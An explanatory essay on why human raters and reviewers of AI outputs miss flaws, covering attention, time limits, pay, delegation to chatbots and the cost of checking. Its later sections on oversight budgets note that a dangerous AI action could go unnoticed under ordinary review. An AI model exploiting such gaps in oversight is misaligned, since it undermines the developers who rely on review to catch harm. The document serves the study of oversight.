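Two raters can miss the same number of flaws for different reasons. One may be unable to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, while the other may often sense that something is wrong but reject an output only when nearly certain. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well a rater can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, and the threshold, or criterion, which is how much evidence of a flaw the rater needs before rejecting an output.

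Let $H$ be the share of flawed outputs that the rater rejects and $A$ the share of sound outputs that the rater rejects. The usual measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(A), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(A)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better sensitivity. A positive $c$ means that the rater is reluctant to reject, and a negative $c$ means that the rater is quick to reject.

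The invented raters from the first section's table rejected 22 of 40 flawed outputs (55%) and 6 of 60 sound ones (10%). Their sensitivity is about 1.4 and their threshold about 0.6. If they lowered the threshold to zero without getting better at spotting flaws, they would reject about 76% of flawed outputs and 24% of sound ones. Their false approval rate would fall from 45% to 24%, but they would also reject more than twice as many sound outputs.

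A high threshold for flagging errors and poor sensitivity to them need different remedies. Telling raters to be stricter can lower the threshold, but it won't help them notice flaws they have missed. In the Moses experiments, financial incentives had little effect on either. Students on flat pay flagged 44% of distorted questions and 11% of sound ones as unanswerable, while those with the most money at stake flagged 46% and 11%.

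### Rare errors, long sessions and narrow searches

Raters usually check one output after another, and people doing repeated checks tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%. This is called the prevalence effect. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues linked it mainly to people becoming less willing to report a target they rarely saw.

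Some of these misses may have happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous response, and the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in more complex pictures, even when they could correct their responses. A rater who can revise a verdict before submitting it might therefore avoid some of these misses, but probably not all.

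There is also evidence of a prevalence effect in reading. Bottoms and colleagues varied how common distorted questions were, and people caught a larger share of the errors when errors were more common. Half of the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments were distorted, so people might miss an even larger share in material with fewer errors. If the same is true of rating, raters could miss a larger share of a model's flaws as the model improves and its flaws become rarer.

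Performance can also decline over a long session. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move in regular steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) attributed the decline in a more recent task to reduced sensitivity, a higher threshold and more frequent lapses of attention.

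This vigilance research applies less directly to rating. Mackworth's signal vanished at once, whereas a flawed sentence stays on the screen and the rater can reread it. Rating also involves more than watching a dial. The clock experiment is a reason to check whether raters miss more flaws late in a shift, but we can't use it to estimate how large any decline would be.

People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. They could see the gorilla easily once the researchers pointed it out,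 just as raters can recognise an overlooked flaw once someone shows it to them.

In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested radiologists with a real medical finding, because spotting a gorilla is not part of their job and missing one might be harmless or even a sign of good concentration. Of the radiologists looking for lung nodules, 66% missed a large breast mass in the same scan, compared with only 3% of those told to look for a wider range of abnormalities.

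These studies used images, and readers go through a text in order instead of searching for a shape, so the effect of the instructions probably carries over to text better than the exact percentages do. Raters often work from a rubric, which may draw their attention away from flaws that fall under none of its criteria. The breast-mass study suggests that telling raters to look for other problems too could make a large difference.

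### Planted errors in scientific papers

The closest of these experiments to rating a long output is a trial of peer review, in which researchers judge a paper before a journal publishes it. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) recruited 607 reviewers from the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received in turn three papers in which the team had planted nine major errors and five minor ones. After the first paper, one group attended a training workshop, another received materials to study alone, and a third received no training.

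Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, so they missed about 70% of them. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a small effect. The error they reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

Inattention is a less certain explanation here than in the Moses experiments. The researchers did not test whether each reviewer could recognise every error, and some reviewers may have lacked the statistical skill. Others may have noticed errors without reporting them, for instance because they had already decided to reject the paper. But reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the rest, so early rejection is less likely to explain the low totals.

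Unlike participants in the laboratory studies, the trial's reviewers read whole papers in their own field and knew that finding faults was part of the job. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that qualified people miss many errors in long texts, though weaker evidence about why they miss them.

### Judging by how an output looks

A rater who does not check a claim still has to give a verdict, and may base it on a confident tone or a neat layout, because noticing these takes much less work than checking a date or following an argument. These cues can be useful if careful-looking answers tend to be more accurate, but they mislead when a model can make a careless answer look careful.

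Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that tone can change how many errors people report. They told language models to answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowd workers reported with those that more careful expert annotators found. Crowd workers underestimated the number of factual errors more when the output was assertive. The models are now old, and the experiment does not isolate attention as the Moses experiments do, because some crowd workers may not have known the relevant facts.

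In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested how five AI judges reacted to a description of the work behind an answer, and found that the judges were not similarly gullible. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user who had several requirements, such as low prices and good service. The recommendation was either correct or failed to meet exactly one requirement. The judge also saw customer reviews, always including one that revealed the error.

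Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied only the description of how the assistant had reached its answer. Every judge assessed each recommendation with no description, with a four-step summary, and with detailed accounts that went through each requirement. In the most elaborate account, the assistant also claimed to have double-checked one requirement, and when the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement it broke. The table gives the combined results for the condition in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

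| Description shown | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Threshold ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed account with claim of extra checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The judges caught nearly every flaw whichever description they saw, but they rejected many more sound answers when the description was detailed. Their ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones changed little, but they became quicker to reject answers, so their overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. If the researchers had measured only accuracy, the judges would have seemed to be getting worse at recognising errors.

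The judges wrongly rejected sound answers partly because they could not tell which restaurant each review described, a reason they gave in about 60% of those cases. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant's name, that complaint disappeared and wrongful rejections became much less common. Three of the judges, all models with publicly available weights, still rejected more sound answers as the description grew more detailed. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, hardly changed.

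Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B was the judge most prone to wrongly rejecting answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, its confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected an answer and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. A developer could not have screened out its mistakes by discarding the verdicts with the lowest confidence.

The experiment cannot show that AI judges resist surface cues when flaws are hard to find. The judges could always see the review that revealed the flaw, and they caught almost every flaw, so a description had little chance to hide one or help expose it. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the test with buried errors. No human raters judged the same answers, so the experiment also cannot show whether a detailed account would make people more suspicious or more trusting.

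## How time limits and pay decide how much gets checked

A rater whose attention lapses can accept a false sentence they have just read. Raters also miss flaws in claims they never check, and how many they check depends on how much time the developer allows and how much effort they choose to put in. Three minutes is too little time to check a long answer, however hard a rater tries, but a rater given an hour may still approve it after two minutes.

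Short time limits and low effort both reduce coverage, the share of an output's checkable claims that the rater checks. They need different remedies, because extra time does little when raters have no reason to use it, and raters who have run out of time can't check much more for a bigger reward.

### How much a rater has time to check

Suppose a model writes a report with 40 factual claims, and the rater has the source documents for all of them. Checking each claim takes 1.5 minutes, so checking all 40 would take 60 minutes. The developer allows ten minutes. Reading the report takes one minute, which leaves nine minutes to check six claims, or 15% of the total.

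In general, if an output has $N$ claims, each check takes $t$ minutes, reading takes $r$ minutes and the developer allows $T$ minutes, the highest coverage a rater can reach is

$$C_{\max} = \min\left(1, \frac{T - r}{tN}\right)$$

If one of the 40 claims is false and the rater picks six at random, they will catch the false one 15% of the time, even if every check is perfect. If three claims are false, the rater misses all of them only when all three are among the 34 unchecked claims. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

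$$1 - \frac{34}{40} \times \frac{33}{39} \times \frac{32}{38} \approx 39\%$$

The chance of catching all three errors is about 0.2%. A rater who finds one and sends the report back has probably missed others.

| Time allowed | Claims checked | Catches a single false claim | Catches at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 15% | 39% |
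| 30 minutes | 19 | 47.5% | 87% |
| 61 minutes | 40 | 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits for a rater who picks claims at random, because real checks are imperfect. If a check exposes a false claim only 80% of the time, the ten-minute rater catches the report's only false claim 12% of the time. Coverage also falls if a model's answers grow longer while the time limit stays the same, and the developer may not notice. If the report had 80 claims and took two minutes to read, a ten-minute limit would leave time for only five checks, or 6% of the claims.

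Adding raters can help or hurt, depending on how the developer combines their verdicts. Suppose one claim in a report is false, and three raters each check six claims at random, which gives each a 15% chance of catching the error. If the developer rejects the report when any rater objects, the chance of catching the error rises to 39%. If the developer takes a majority vote, it falls to 6%, because at least two raters must check the false claim. Majority votes work well when every rater has checked every claim and some have made mistakes, but when each rater checks only a few claims, a rater who finds the error is usually outvoted.

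Dividing the claims among seven raters would be more efficient, because they could check all 40 in about ten minutes. This works only if each claim is true or false by itself. In the lease example, one rater might check the summary against clause 4 and another might read clause 19, and neither would see that clause 19 limits clause 4.

Raters don't choose at random which claims to check. They can do better than these figures if false claims tend to look doubtful, but will do worse if false claims look safe or take longest to check.

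### Skimming a passage and reading it

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used a time limit to find hard questions. They wanted to test whether language models could understand long texts, so they collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. They had some people answer with a time limit and others without one, to find out which questions people could answer by skimming.

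Both groups came from the same pool of 45 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All 45 had passed a reading test that most applicants failed. In the timed task, a worker read a question and its four possible answers, then opened the passage, which disappeared after 40 seconds. The worker then had five more seconds to answer. In the untimed task, a worker read the whole passage carefully and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

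Timed readers answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Untimed readers answered 91.2% correctly. In both tasks the passage contained everything needed for the answer, so the timed readers had access to the facts but not enough time to find them and think about them.

Part of this gap comes from how Pang and colleagues built the dataset. They paid question writers a bonus for questions that most timed readers got wrong, so the questions were harder to answer by skimming than ordinary ones. Readers also earned a bonus of only 20 cents for a correct answer in the timed task, compared with 50 cents in the untimed one. The untimed readers also helped set the gold labels, which were a majority vote of their answers and the writer's. To estimate human accuracy more fairly, the researchers gave 367 of the questions to new readers. The majority answer of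 three new readers matched the gold label 93.5% of the time, so marking readers against their own answers cannot explain most of the gap.

With practice, the timed readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned better ways to search a passage. They also correctly answered 83.8% of a set of deliberately easy questions that a keyword search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line. An experienced rater with a search function can therefore check more in the same time, at least when the flaw contains a word worth searching for. The omission in the lease summary would be hard to find this way, because a rater has to suspect an exception for late rent before searching for one.

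Forty-five seconds is an extreme limit. Wen and colleagues, who took the questions for their reading task from this dataset, allowed three minutes.

Software engineers have studied less extreme limits, because companies have long asked programmers to read code for defects before using it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of the defects, even after the researchers accounted for the developers' ability. Reviewing code at 200 lines an hour or slower was effective, but still found only somewhat more than half of the defects.

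These reviewers had written the programs themselves, which is about as close to knowledge parity as people can get. But the study was not an experiment, and some reviews may have been slow because the developer kept finding defects and stopping to record them. That would make slow reading look more useful than it is. QuALITY does not have this problem because the researchers set the time limit.

### When checking does not pay

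Even when raters have plenty of time, whether they use it to check depends partly on what they give up by checking and what they gain from it.

Say that a check takes 1.5 minutes of a rater's time, which is worth $20 an hour, so that each check costs $0.50. That wage is within the range of $12 to $25 an hour for simple AI training tasks that Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* takes from Mercor's survey of pay data. Suppose also that 2% of claims are false and that the rater gains $3 for catching one, whether as a bonus or through a better quality score. The expected gain from a check is

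$$0.02 \times \$3 = \$0.06$$

Checking costs the rater $0.50 and earns $0.06 on average, so it loses money. It would cover its cost only if catching a false claim earned at least $25, or if at least one claim in six were false.

A rater can reasonably skip every one of these checks and still approve flawed outputs most of the time. If a report makes 40 claims, each with a 2% chance of being false independently of the others, the rater has little reason to check any particular claim, but the chance that at least one is false is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%.

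A rater who follows these incentives would still check suspicious-looking claims. If a strange date had a one in four chance of being wrong, checking it would gain $0.75 on average and cost $0.50. So the rater would catch errors that look odd but approve plausible ones. The pattern is much the same in the Moses illusion, except that here the rater chooses not to check.

How raters are paid determines who bears the cost of a check. A rater on hourly pay with no timer loses no money by checking carefully, though it may still be tiring. A rater paid a fixed amount per task loses time that could be spent earning money on the next one. Specialists' time costs more. At $150 an hour, a 1.5-minute check costs $3.75, which is more than the $3 reward for catching a false claim, even when the claim is certain to be false.

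Economists study the developer's side of this as a problem of costly monitoring. An approval looks the same whether the rater checked every claim or none, so to find out which happened, the developer has to pay someone to redo the work. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of "costly state verification", a lender who cannot see how a borrower's project turned out pays to investigate only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay. By the same reasoning, a developer with little money for audits should spend much of it on approvals, because those are the verdicts a lazy rater would give.

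Audits can replace bonuses, but only if the penalties are large. Suppose the developer rechecks one rating in 20 and penalises the rater for any false claim they missed. With 2% of claims false, a check worth $0.50 of the rater's time pays only if the penalty is at least

$$\frac{\$0.50}{0.02 \times 0.05} = \$500$$

No platform could easily fine a rater that much for one mistake, but losing the job might cost the rater as much. The threat of losing the job works only if the rater believes careful work will prevent it. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), the terms of Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, let it close an account immediately, without warning and for any reason.

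Pang and colleagues used a cheaper form of monitoring. They made one in ten timed questions an easy one with a known answer, and removed workers who got fewer than half of these right. This catches people who click at random but misses those who make an honest, shallow attempt, because that is enough to answer an easy question.

Rational inattention is a related idea, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced. People cannot take in all the information available to them, so they spend their limited attention where it is most valuable. In a common version of the theory, each unit of information (measured by how much it reduces uncertainty) costs the person an amount $\lambda$. If a correct verdict is worth $v$ to a rater and a wrong one is worth nothing, the best policy is to approve everything without looking whenever the share of flawed outputs is below

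$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{v/\lambda}}$$

If a correct verdict is worth three times as much as a unit of information costs, looking for flaws is no longer worth the effort once the flaw rate falls below about 4.7%. Doubling the value of a correct verdict lowers this cut-off to about 0.25%. This gives a reason besides habit why raters might miss more flaws as a model improves and its flaws become rarer.

These models leave out raters' pride in their work and their concern for whoever will use the AI model. They also assume that raters become more accurate when they put in more effort, which is only partly true. Monetary incentives did little to reduce the Moses illusion, where people had nothing to look up and could only read more closely. Incentives are more likely to matter when raters have to decide whether to open a source document.

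### What raters report about their time and pay

Developers rarely publish how long they allow for each rating, so most public information comes from raters who spoke to journalists. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reviewed internal documents and interviewed six people who rated answers for Google through outside companies. Some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes, and pay started at $14 an hour. The raters assessed answers on subjects as different as medication doses and state laws.

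The instructions also limited how much raters should check. They told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said that judging helpfulness did not require a "rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong year for his film *Moonwalker*, which the instructions called a minor error for a question about who Jackson was. A rater could have found this error in seconds and still given it little weight, as the instructions directed, so an error can survive the rating even when the rater notices it.

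Google replied that some of the raters were probably judging tone or presentation rather than accuracy. It said that ratings did not directly affect its models' outputs and were only one of the ways it improved accuracy. It also denied one rater's claim that software flagged raters for taking too long.

Time limits were still short two years later. Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, which summarises Wired's reporting, mentions strict timers of about five minutes. GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, paid raters it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour and those who came through other agencies $18 to $22. Nobody outside Google knows how many people do this work, but The Nation (2025) reported an estimate of up to 12,000 across seven to ten contractors.

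More recent accounts describe the same pressure on better-paid specialists. bianet interviewed a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed per task soon after she started, while the number of people on the project tripled. The client withheld pay for any task that ran over, so a rater who stopped to check one more claim risked losing the pay for the whole task. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers on these platforms, and nearly all said that demands had grown while the time per task and the pay had fallen, according to an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada described in Infobae. A designer was labelling videos for Meta at $21 an hour when her project ended, then reappeared days later under another name at $16.

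These accounts come from people who chose to talk, often because they were unhappy, so they are a poor guide to the average rater. None of the journalists measured how many flaws the raters missed. A rater with only three or five minutes for the 40-claim report could check one or two claims, though that may be plenty of time for a short answer, and many ratings concern style. Some of Google's raters also lacked the knowledge to judge medical answers, which more time alone would not have fixed.

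### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

A rater who finds the work tedious can now have a language model do it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) tested for this in a summarising task on Mechanical Turk. The researchers recorded workers' keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, and trained a program to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

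A larger 2023 study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about 30% of workers used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut use by about half. The effect of such a small inconvenience suggests that many of these workers were saving effort and were not determined to cheat.

Both studies asked workers to write summaries, the kind of task where a language model saves the most typing. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so a model saves less effort there, though it can still spare the worker from reading two long answers. A chosen answer also leaves almost no evidence of who or what chose it, so the same detection methods don't work on ratings. The figures are from 2023 and show only that using a model to do the work was common among crowd workers soon after chatbots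 appeared.

Newer evidence about rating itself consists of only a few people's accounts. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays an investigation that 404 Media published in September 2026. Two of the three OpenAI contractors who spoke to 404 Media said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One worker said colleagues used it all the time, and that nothing else would get a person removed as quickly. Some of this work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, so good pay does not remove the temptation to use AI. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it forbids using language models on its projects and removes anyone it catches.

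Contractors who take shortcuts are hard to catch. The instructions for auditors forbid AI detection software as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern instead, using clues such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one, which no detector of AI text could find.

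Using a chatbot does not always lower the quality of a worker's output. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, model-assisted summaries were of high quality but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use models, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A tired rater might well catch more flaws with a chatbot than without one. But the developer would be paying for independent human judgement and unknowingly getting a model's judgement, which might carry consistent biases.

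### More code than reviewers can read

Time per output also shrinks when a model produces more outputs for the same people to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through this change. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

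By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it attributed about 90% of them to AI. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, the pace Kemerer and Paulk found effective, reviewing it would take about 18 minutes, up from about 10.

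| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from 39% to 21% while the volume grew 3.1 times, so the total number of commented reviews rose by roughly two thirds. But the number of reviewers also grew by half, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. This is what we would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention to spread over a growing amount of work.

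A reviewer who approves without comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, so these figures measure visible effort, not how much was checked. One result suggests that reviewers are not especially careless with AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those attributed to AI were just as likely to get a human review as the others and received about 9% more human comments.

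The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly as careful human reviews became less common, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-attributed change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If many more serious defects had got through, engineers should have had to undo more changes, so these results are evidence against alarm. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had not been finding much.

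He and his colleagues read the result more narrowly, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Engineers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it, so the measure misses defects that nobody has found yet, and it reveals little about whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI more for safer changes. The study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. The researchers recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

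These reviewers were deciding whether to use the code, not rating it for training. Their situation was still close to a rater's, because they could read all the code and its history and mainly lacked time.

### The cost of overseeing each action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that this shortage is the central problem of overseeing AI. He thinks the more important case in practice is one where an AI takes a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them if they investigated for long enough, but the time needed for each is far too expensive. Discussions of scalable oversight usually imagine a different case, which he also thinks matters, where an extremely powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that people could never understand.

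On this view, the purpose of scalable oversight is to get better judgements for the same cost, or equally good judgements for less. Developers have to oversee many actions and would not spend most of an AI project's money on judging one, so they must set a budget for each. That budget determines how subtle a problem they can detect.

If an action is so subtle that judging it would cost more than the whole project, it makes no difference whether people could have understood it with unlimited money. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected on an ordinary budget, but implausible that it would if the developer spent the entire project budget examining it.

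One example in the discussion under the essay is an AI that adds a feature to a program and submits the code for review. The reviewer has to decide how good the code is and whether it does any harm, such as creating a security weakness. That requires understanding the relevant parts of the program and the AI's tests, but not knowing the best possible way to write the feature. So the argument applies even when the rater knows everything relevant, and also in some cases where the model is the better programmer.

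Shlegeris separates two ways in which slow oversight can fail. Throughput is too low when the developer cannot produce enough verdicts of the required quality within the budget. Latency is too high when each verdict arrives too late to be useful. For example, an AI agent that has to wait for approval before a risky action would be much less efficient if each approval took a day. Late verdicts also make training less effective when the model is changing as it learns, because they apply to outputs from an earlier version.

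Hiring more reviewers raises throughput but does not make any single verdict faster. That requires splitting one check among several people or making the check itself quicker. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers could not keep up with the volume, and pull requests attributed to AI also took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to completion.

One reply is that developers should spend more on each rating, and Shlegeris partly agrees. He says that if larger models learn more from each example during reinforcement learning, the best way to train powerful models may be to collect far fewer labels and pay much more for each. He thinks people often neglect this possibility, and asks for research on the trade-off between the quality and quantity of labels. A reader replied with a paper in which larger models learned from fewer examples in reinforcement learning.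 That finding doesn't settle whether the effect is strong enough to change how developers should spend their money.

At $20 an hour, a ten-minute rating of the 40-claim report costs $3.33 and a full check costs about $20. With $100,000, a developer could buy 30,000 quick ratings or about 4,900 full ones. Raters would check a similar number of claims either way, 180,000 in the quick ratings and about 197,000 in the full ones. But raters doing quick ratings would approve 85% of reports that contain a single false claim, while those doing full ones would approve none if every check is perfect.

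The quick ratings could still be useful for training if raters chose claims at random. Raters would approve 85% of reports with one false claim and all sound reports, and a reward model trained on enough verdicts could learn the difference. But if raters always skipped the same kind of claim, such as any that took more than three minutes to check, they would approve reports with false claims of that kind as often as sound ones. More quick ratings would not help find those flaws, but a smaller number of full checks could.

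The case for fewer, more expensive labels is strongest where raters' omissions are systematic, provided the model can learn from a few examples. The extra money helps only if raters check more thoroughly. Unlimited time was not enough to ensure this in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, and a rater who earns more for each report may still approve it after the usual ten minutes. Collecting fewer labels also doesn't shorten the wait for each one, so if a check takes an hour, an agent that needs the verdict before it can act still has to wait that long.

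## When an error is harder to find than to make

A rater with plenty of time, fair pay and full concentration can still approve a false claim. Suppose a model mentions that 8051 is a prime number, meaning that it is divisible only by 1 and itself. The rater needs only to know how to divide to check this, and they do. But if they try each prime in turn, starting with 2, the first 22 all leave a remainder. They find the error only when they reach the 23rd prime, 83, because 83 × 97 = 8051.

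Finding the error in the model's claim that 8051 is prime took 23 divisions by successive primes, and a rater who stopped after 20 would have found nothing wrong. If someone had told the rater "83 × 97", a single multiplication would have exposed the error. The model did none of this work. It could have made the claim because 8051, like many primes, is odd and does not end in 5. It need not have known that the claim was false, so the rater lacked no fact that the model had.

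The rater lacks enough skill at checking, which includes knowing where to look. For example, 8051 is 49 less than 8100, so it equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Many people learned the rule for the difference of two squares at school but would not think to use it here, which is a small example of the problem of logical omniscience.

Confirming a true claim takes even longer than refuting this false one. 8053 is prime, and to confirm it a rater has to try dividing by all 24 primes up to its square root, which is just under 90.

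### Checking compared with producing

Rating relies on the intuition that judging an output is easier than producing it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) use this intuition as a reason to expect that models can find flaws in their own outputs. They compare it to the relation between P and NP in computer science.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does 8051 have a divisor between 1 and itself?" is in NP because the divisor 83 proves that the answer is yes. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is also in NP because a correctly completed grid proves that it does.

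Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, meaning that their solutions are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved this. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) therefore overstate the case in *The Future of Facts* when they cite P and NP and call generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems.

Even if P and NP do differ, that is only limited comfort to raters. The theory assumes that someone supplies the proof, and a model that writes "8051 is prime" supplies none. It also treats the two possible verdicts differently. For an output made up of steps,

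$$\text{flawed} \iff \exists i:\ \text{step } i \text{ is wrong}, \qquad \text{sound} \iff \forall i:\ \text{step } i \text{ is right}$$

A rater can justify rejecting an output by finding one wrong step, but can fully justify approving it only by checking every step.

If every step of an argument is on the page and easy to judge, the time for a full check grows in proportion to the argument's length. In the theory, that counts as quick, but at a minute a step, an argument of 10,000 steps would take a person about a month of full-time work. The number of checks grows much faster when a claim covers every case and nobody has listed the cases. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

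Language models may be poorly prepared to check claims about every step. *When Verification Fails* (2026) argues that most training tasks reward finding any supporting evidence, so models get little practice at checking every condition. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, checked its own answers to 200 competition mathematics problems and 200 difficult science questions. Telling it to check constraints more strictly improved its reasoning when it rejected answers.

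Raters judge outputs that may be wrong, so the effort of checking an output should be compared with the effort of producing one that merely looks right. The usual comparison is with the effort of producing a correct one. Solving a hard sudoku takes longer than checking the solution, but filling the empty squares with random digits takes less time than either. A language model can write a false sentence with as little computation as a true one.

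### Easy and hard checks

How much easier checking is than producing therefore depends on what a full check involves.

| Output | What a full check involves |
|---|---|
| Completed sudoku | Confirming that all 27 rows, columns and boxes contain the digits 1 to 9 |
| Program with complete tests | Running the tests |
| Long argument | Judging every step and how the steps fit together |
| Program that has to be secure | Considering everything an attacker could do with it |
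| Research plan | Predicting what each part of the plan would find |

A completed sudoku that passes its 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, has no flaw left to find. Checking a program is almost as conclusive when its tests cover everything it should do, though somebody has to write those tests correctly. Security weaknesses are harder to find because ordinary tests show whether a program does what it should, while a security weakness is something extra that it does. A reviewer who understands every line may still not think of the strange input that an attacker would try.

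Checking a research plan can be as hard as producing it. Saunders and colleagues use the example of asking how to solve climate change. Judging an answer may require answering complex economic questions, which may themselves require predictions about the effects of climate change. A rater can still find some flaws in a plan, such as a missing control group, but checking would not reveal a result that nobody could have foreseen.

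### What untimed raters missed

The OpenAI experiment by Saunders and colleagues is the best-known evidence that raters miss flaws even without a time limit. Workers read a passage, such as a short story or a news article, and judged a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting. The passages in the main experiment were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Each summary came from a model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from the same person trying to include a hard-to-detect flaw.

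The workers listed as many different criticisms as they could. Their instructions were to work long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. In half of the cases, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model that Saunders and colleagues had trained on human-written critiques, and they could adopt any of the model's critiques with a click.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
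|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that workers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries that workers criticised | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Workers found 27% of the planted flaws without help and 45% with critiques. Like the hint "83 × 97", the critiques pointed to a problem in a passage that the workers already had in front of them. Workers took little extra time and accepted about the same share of invalid criticisms as before, so the 18-point gain is a rough minimum for the share of planted flaws that they overlooked but could recognise. Both percentages have a standard error of five points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

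It is less clear why the workers missed so much. Casper and colleagues blame the difficulty of the task, but Saunders and colleagues say it was not hard for their workers, who took up to about ten minutes. The instructions also told workers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some may have missed flaws they could have caught because they never read the sentence that revealed them.

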